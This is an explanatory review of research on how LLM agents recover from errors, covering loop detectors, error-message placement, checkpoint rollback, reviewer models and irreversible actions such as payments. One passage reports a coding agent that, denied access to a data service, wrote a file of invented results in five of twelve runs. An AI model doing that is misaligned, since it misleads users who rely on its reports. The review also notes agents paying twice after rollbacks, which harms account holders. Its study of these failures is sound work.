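*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested agents by asking for a step they had already completed. The tests kept the history the same and varied either the form of the request or how the agent could see its progress. The larger of two Qwen models checked that the step's prerequisites were met and then repeated it. An accurate checklist helped only partly, and a message in the user's turn that named the step helped most.

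This supports the idea that models act on signs of trouble only when those signs take a familiar form, because the checklist already contained the fact the agent needed. It also fits Tsui's finding that a single "Wait" removed most of the blind spot. However, an explicit message also makes a fact more prominent and may include instructions, so familiarity may not be the only reason it works.

### The argument for a deeper lack

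The case for a lack that examples can't cure has three premises:

1. Agents miss errors that any system monitoring its own work would catch.
2. They miss them because nothing in the model registers that it has made an error.
3. This comes from the way models are built and learn, so examples of recovery can't supply what is missing.

Agents miss obvious errors, which shows that their self-monitoring is unreliable but not that it is absent. They repeat calls that are still visible in their context, and in failed runs they often fail to use evidence against their beliefs. But writers also overlook typos in drafts they have read many times, and we don't conclude that they can't monitor themselves. The comparison has limits, because agents also make errors that few people would make. One waited 81 turns for a reply from someone it had never written to.

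The second premise is about the model's internals, so behavioural tests can't establish it. A model that lacks an error signal will make the same mistakes as a model that doesn't use the one it has. When Zheng and colleagues prompted the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it identified the failing step in at most 14% of the short transcripts, but a probe of its activations identified it in 48%. An accurate probe doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows that the information is present but not that the model has any mechanism for using it. Activations also encode which code repository an agent is working in, and that isn't self-monitoring.

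The third premise is hard to reconcile with the effects of training. DeLoop almost eliminated loops in one small model, and Tsui's short training on reasoning examples taught another to correct many inserted errors. These models may have learned to handle only particular kinds of error. Wu and colleagues' models, for example, noticed inserted errors far more often than real ones. This is a serious objection to training on artificial errors, but models also improved when trained on their own failures, which suggests that the choice of examples was part of the problem.

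Models therefore probably have some error signal, although the signal about a particular attempt seems much weaker than one would expect from the headline scores. The behaviour of agents best fits the claim that models respond mainly to familiar forms. The evidence does not show a deficit that suitable training couldn't fix.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would have to study an agent's own errors, keep the difficulty constant, and look at both activations and behaviour. It could work like this:

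1. Let an agent choose its next action many times from the same saved state. Keep the states where it sometimes acts correctly and sometimes makes an error that triggers no error message. Exclude errors that it can't repair even with a full explanation.
2. Train a probe on the activations just after each action, before the result arrives. Test it on new states and new kinds of task.
3. Let the agent continue after its errors. Compare runs without help, runs in which the harness warns it whenever the probe detects an error, and runs with equally frequent warnings at random moments. Give the warnings in several forms, such as an error message, a note from the user and an entry in a table.
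4. Train one copy of the agent on recoveries from some kinds of its own errors, and another on the same number of error-free runs. Then test both on other kinds of error.

The probe and the warnings would separate the three versions of the self-monitoring claim:

| Version | Probe, comparing actions from the same state | Warnings based on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | No better than guessing | No better than random warnings |
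| Unused signal | Better than guessing | Help in every form |
| Familiar forms only | Better than guessing | Help mainly as error messages or user notes |

The last step would test the data-gap hypothesis. If the copy trained on recoveries also corrected more errors of kinds it had never practised, missing training examples would be a good explanation. If it improved only on the kinds it had practised, even after varied training, the case that models lack the ability to monitor themselves would be much stronger.

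Some of the material already exists. The 500 software repairs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used come with ten attempts by each model and the exact text the model read. Researchers would still have to mark where each failed attempt first went wrong and restore the software to its state at that point.

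## Can software around the model do the recovering?

Developers can address poor recovery without knowing its cause. The harness can watch for repeated calls, present error messages differently, and save copies of the agent's work so that it can restore one later. These measures help most when a program outside the model detects that the work is wrong and all the damage is in files the harness controls. They help less when the failure goes unreported, and they can't reverse a payment the agent has made.

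### Detecting repeated calls

The stuck detector in OpenHands examines everything since the user's last message. It flags an agent if any of these happens:

- the same action gets the same result four times;
- the same action leads to an error three times;
- the agent sends three messages in a row without progress;
- two steps alternate for six cycles;
- the agent repeatedly exceeds the model's context limit.

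A harness can detect repeated calls and stop the run. The threshold varies between harnesses. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that looks for identical calls among the latest 20 and catches a loop within three repetitions. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures.

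Detectors that need exact matches are easy to escape by accident. An agent that looks for a missing file as "report.txt", then "./report.txt", then by its full path has made three different calls, so they don't count as a repeat. OpenHands also compares the reasoning the agent gives for each action, so an agent can repeat a command indefinitely without being detected if it words its reason differently each time.

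A detector can also interrupt useful repetition. The terminal detector compares calls but not results, so it would flag an agent repeatedly checking on a long computation, even if each result shows progress. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, lets developers exempt tools that are harmless to call repeatedly, but developers need to know which tools those are.

After the harness detects a loop, the agent still has to do something different. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system for genetic analysis whose open model tends to repeat a tool call when it should finish. Reminding the model to write its summary ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. These loops were easier to fix because the agent only needed to stop. An agent stuck halfway through a task needs a better next step, and Chen and colleagues' model kept proposing repeats even when the harness refused to run them.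 OpenRouter's detector can hand one turn to a stronger model, which may find a better step.

### How an error message reaches the model

A harness can also move an error message from its normal place inside the tool's result to elsewhere in the model's input. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether this changes what 13 open models do next. It used three kinds of error: temporary errors, where the model should repeat the call; errors the model could fix by changing an argument; and permanent errors, where it should stop and tell the user.

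When a temporary error stayed in the tool's result, five of the six models in the main experiment repeated the call at most 37% of the time. When the researchers instead removed the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's message, the same five models almost always chose the right action after temporary and fixable errors. A sentence of advice inside the tool's result also helped, but for four models the same advice worked better in the note.

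Removing the failed call made Llama models less likely to stop after permanent errors. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of these errors when the message was in its usual place, but after only 2% when the failed call was removed. Keeping the call and putting the note in a new user message after it made the model stop every time. This version also increased the rate of correct actions by 34 percentage points for both models tested on failures inserted into real coding sessions.

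The same information had more effect in a user's message than in a tool's output, which supports the idea that models respond mainly to familiar signs of trouble.

Woo and colleagues built this method into the software that runs the model and tested it on whole tasks. On ToolMaze, the test with faulty tools, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary faults, where Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 3% to 43%. On the 24 tasks from Kraishan's experiment, the method made no measurable difference.

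The software is limited by having to infer the kind of error from its wording. It gave the right advice for 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 4%, and none for the rest. A version that was given the exact fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the less effective place. Tools that label their errors clearly might therefore help agents more than software that is better at inferring them.

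In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a file of invented results in five.

Because a retry can duplicate a payment, Woo and colleagues recommend giving this advice only for calls that are safe to repeat.

### Returning to a checkpoint

A clearer message doesn't repair damage the agent has already done. For that, a harness can save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the agent's context and its files, and *roll back* to one of them later. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let the agent choose when to do this:

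1. The harness records the context and the state of the working folder at every model call.
2. When the agent decides that its current approach is failing, it asks for a list of earlier checkpoints.
3. It picks one and writes a note to its restored self about what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. The harness restores the files and the context from that moment, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

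The test of AgentRewind used 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program returned the first unmet requirement. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row. The table compares AgentRewind with continuing from the current state and with restarting from scratch using notes on earlier failures.

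| Method | Success, GPT-5.4 | Success, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |
| AgentRewind without restoring files | 43.9% | – |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% | – |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% | – |

With GPT-5.4, restarting with notes gave more than half the improvement over continuing that AgentRewind did. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over restarting could be due to chance.

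An incomplete rollback can be worse than no rollback. When the harness restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4 did much worse than when it continued without a rollback, probably because its context no longer matched the files. It also did worse without the note, probably because it was more likely to repeat its mistake.

One task shows why going back part of the way can be better than starting again. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then catalogue a collection without changing the six deliberately damaged files in it. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid images.

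- The agent that continued made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals.
- The agent that started again got the originals back each time but lost its repairs. It failed in all 26 restarts.
- With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program. It kept the repairs, recovered the original files and completed the task with the right setting.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, rolling back with AgentRewind succeeded on 83.1% of the 89 tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing without rollback and 70.8% for starting again. The difference between rolling back and continuing is about four tasks. The benchmark suits rollback well because many of its tasks involve steps that ordinary tools can't reverse, and a program alerts the agent when its work is wrong.

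Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had failed without rollback and resumed each one both with and without it. The agent completed 15 runs with AgentRewind's rollback and four without it, so 35 of the 50 still failed even with rollback.

### Deciding when to go back

Outside such tests, there is often no program to report that the work is wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a reviewer instead. The reviewer is the same model as the agent, but it has a separate prompt and checks the run at intervals. The agent can request a rollback, but the reviewer can reject the request.

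After each review that lets the agent continue, the reviewer rates how urgently it should look again, from 0 to 1. If this urgency is ρ, the next scheduled review comes after

4 + (1 − ρ) × 4

steps, so an agent in apparent trouble gets another review after four steps and one that is doing well gets eight. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, another prompt finds the part of the run where the trouble probably began. It then looks for the latest checkpoint in that part from which the agent could avoid the problem, so as to keep as much good work as possible.

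The method, called Rollback-Induced Reflection, also lets the agent keep what it learned about its environment and why the attempt failed, but not claims about its current situation. For example, the agent may remember that a key was in the kitchen, but not that it is holding the key, because the rollback has put the key back.

The researchers tested the method on household tasks in ALFWorld, school science experiments in ScienceWorld and research questions in GAIA. They compared it with two methods that give the agent written feedback, one that searches through alternative actions, and an older rollback system. The table shows each method's average success across the three benchmarks.

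| Model | No recovery method | Best of the other four methods | Rollback-Induced Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

The other four methods all made DeepSeek-V3 worse on average, so adding a recovery system does not always help. With Qwen3.8-27B, combining the older rollback system with written feedback reached 74.8%, close to the new method.

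Rollback and memory worked better together than separately. On ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 69.4% of tasks with rollback alone, 70.5% with memory alone and 76.8% with both. The full method needed about ten extra model calls per task.

Scheduled reviews can catch problems that the agent doesn't report. In one GAIA run, the agent tried several ways to open a spreadsheet, but the programs it needed were not installed. It never asked for a rollback, and it repeated a command that had already produced no new information. A scheduled review triggered a rollback, and the agent then extracted the text with a simpler tool. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might have found this solution without a rollback, since the failed commands had done no damage.

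The reviewer may also miss an error, especially if it uses the same model as the agent. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent model reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of their failed runs, but they didn't test one. The second model that read Zhao and colleagues' coding runs missed most of the runs that could no longer recover.

### Repeating the same plan after a rollback

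Returning an agent to an earlier state doesn't give it a better plan. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough to recover only 35 of their 95 failed runs, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or instructions again.

Yu and colleagues describe an example from ALFWorld in which the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel, and because it could hold only one object, every later attempt to pick something up produced the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed the failures to the sink and the objects. The early rollbacks returned the agent to a point where it was already holding the towel.

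The fourth rollback went back far enough to empty the agent's hand, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again. Memory usually helps an agent avoid mistakes, but by then its memory contained a false note that the cloth couldn't be picked up, which discouraged the action it needed. The agent ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

Training may help agents make better use of rollback. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained model a rollback tool in four environments, and its success rate fell slightly in all of them. They then trained a model both to act after a rollback and to write useful notes about failed attempts. In Minesweeper, this model succeeded 58.8% of the time without rollback, 63.5% with it, and 95.3% when it also had up to three attempts guided by its notes. The best competing method reached 70.8% under the same rules. Minesweeper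 may suit this approach especially well, because a failed attempt can reveal where a mine is.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Suppose an agent has to pay Bob $500 and record the payment. The harness saves a checkpoint. The agent then updates a ledger file, writes itself a note, sends the money and emails Bob. Its next tool call crashes, and the harness automatically returns the agent to the checkpoint.

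| What the agent changed | State after the rollback |
|---|---|
| Ledger file | Restored to the earlier version |
| Agent's note and its record of these steps | Removed |
| Email to Bob | Still in his inbox |
| Payment | Still made, but the agent has no record of it |

The agent's files and context now match each other but not the bank's records, so it is likely to pay Bob again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of payment with a simulated bank that rejected any transfer with a repeated reference number. After a rollback, the agent paid twice in all ten trials because it created a new reference number each time. In ten trials without a rollback, it never paid twice.

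A note about the failed attempt could prevent this only if it mentions the payment, and an agent whose run crashes may not get to write one. Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including repeated charges and emails sent twice. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that even a checkpoint of the agent's entire system does not generally restore mailboxes, payment systems or other outside services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes the ability to undo such outside effects as even rarer than other kinds of rollback.

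Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls that survives a rollback. If the agent tried to make the same payment again, the harness would return the old receipt without sending more money. If the amount or recipient had changed, it would block the call and show the agent the earlier call. They have not yet built this system, and the model that compares the calls could make mistakes.

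Such a log would prevent the second payment but not reverse the first. If the agent had paid the wrong person, it would have to ask for the money back, and some errors cannot be fixed. The harness would have to stop those before the agent acts, but checking actions in advance can also block useful work. When Zhuang and colleagues had a small safety model approve or reject every action, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose slightly, from 33.7% to 36.2%. Checking only payments, messages and deletions would interrupt the agent less often.
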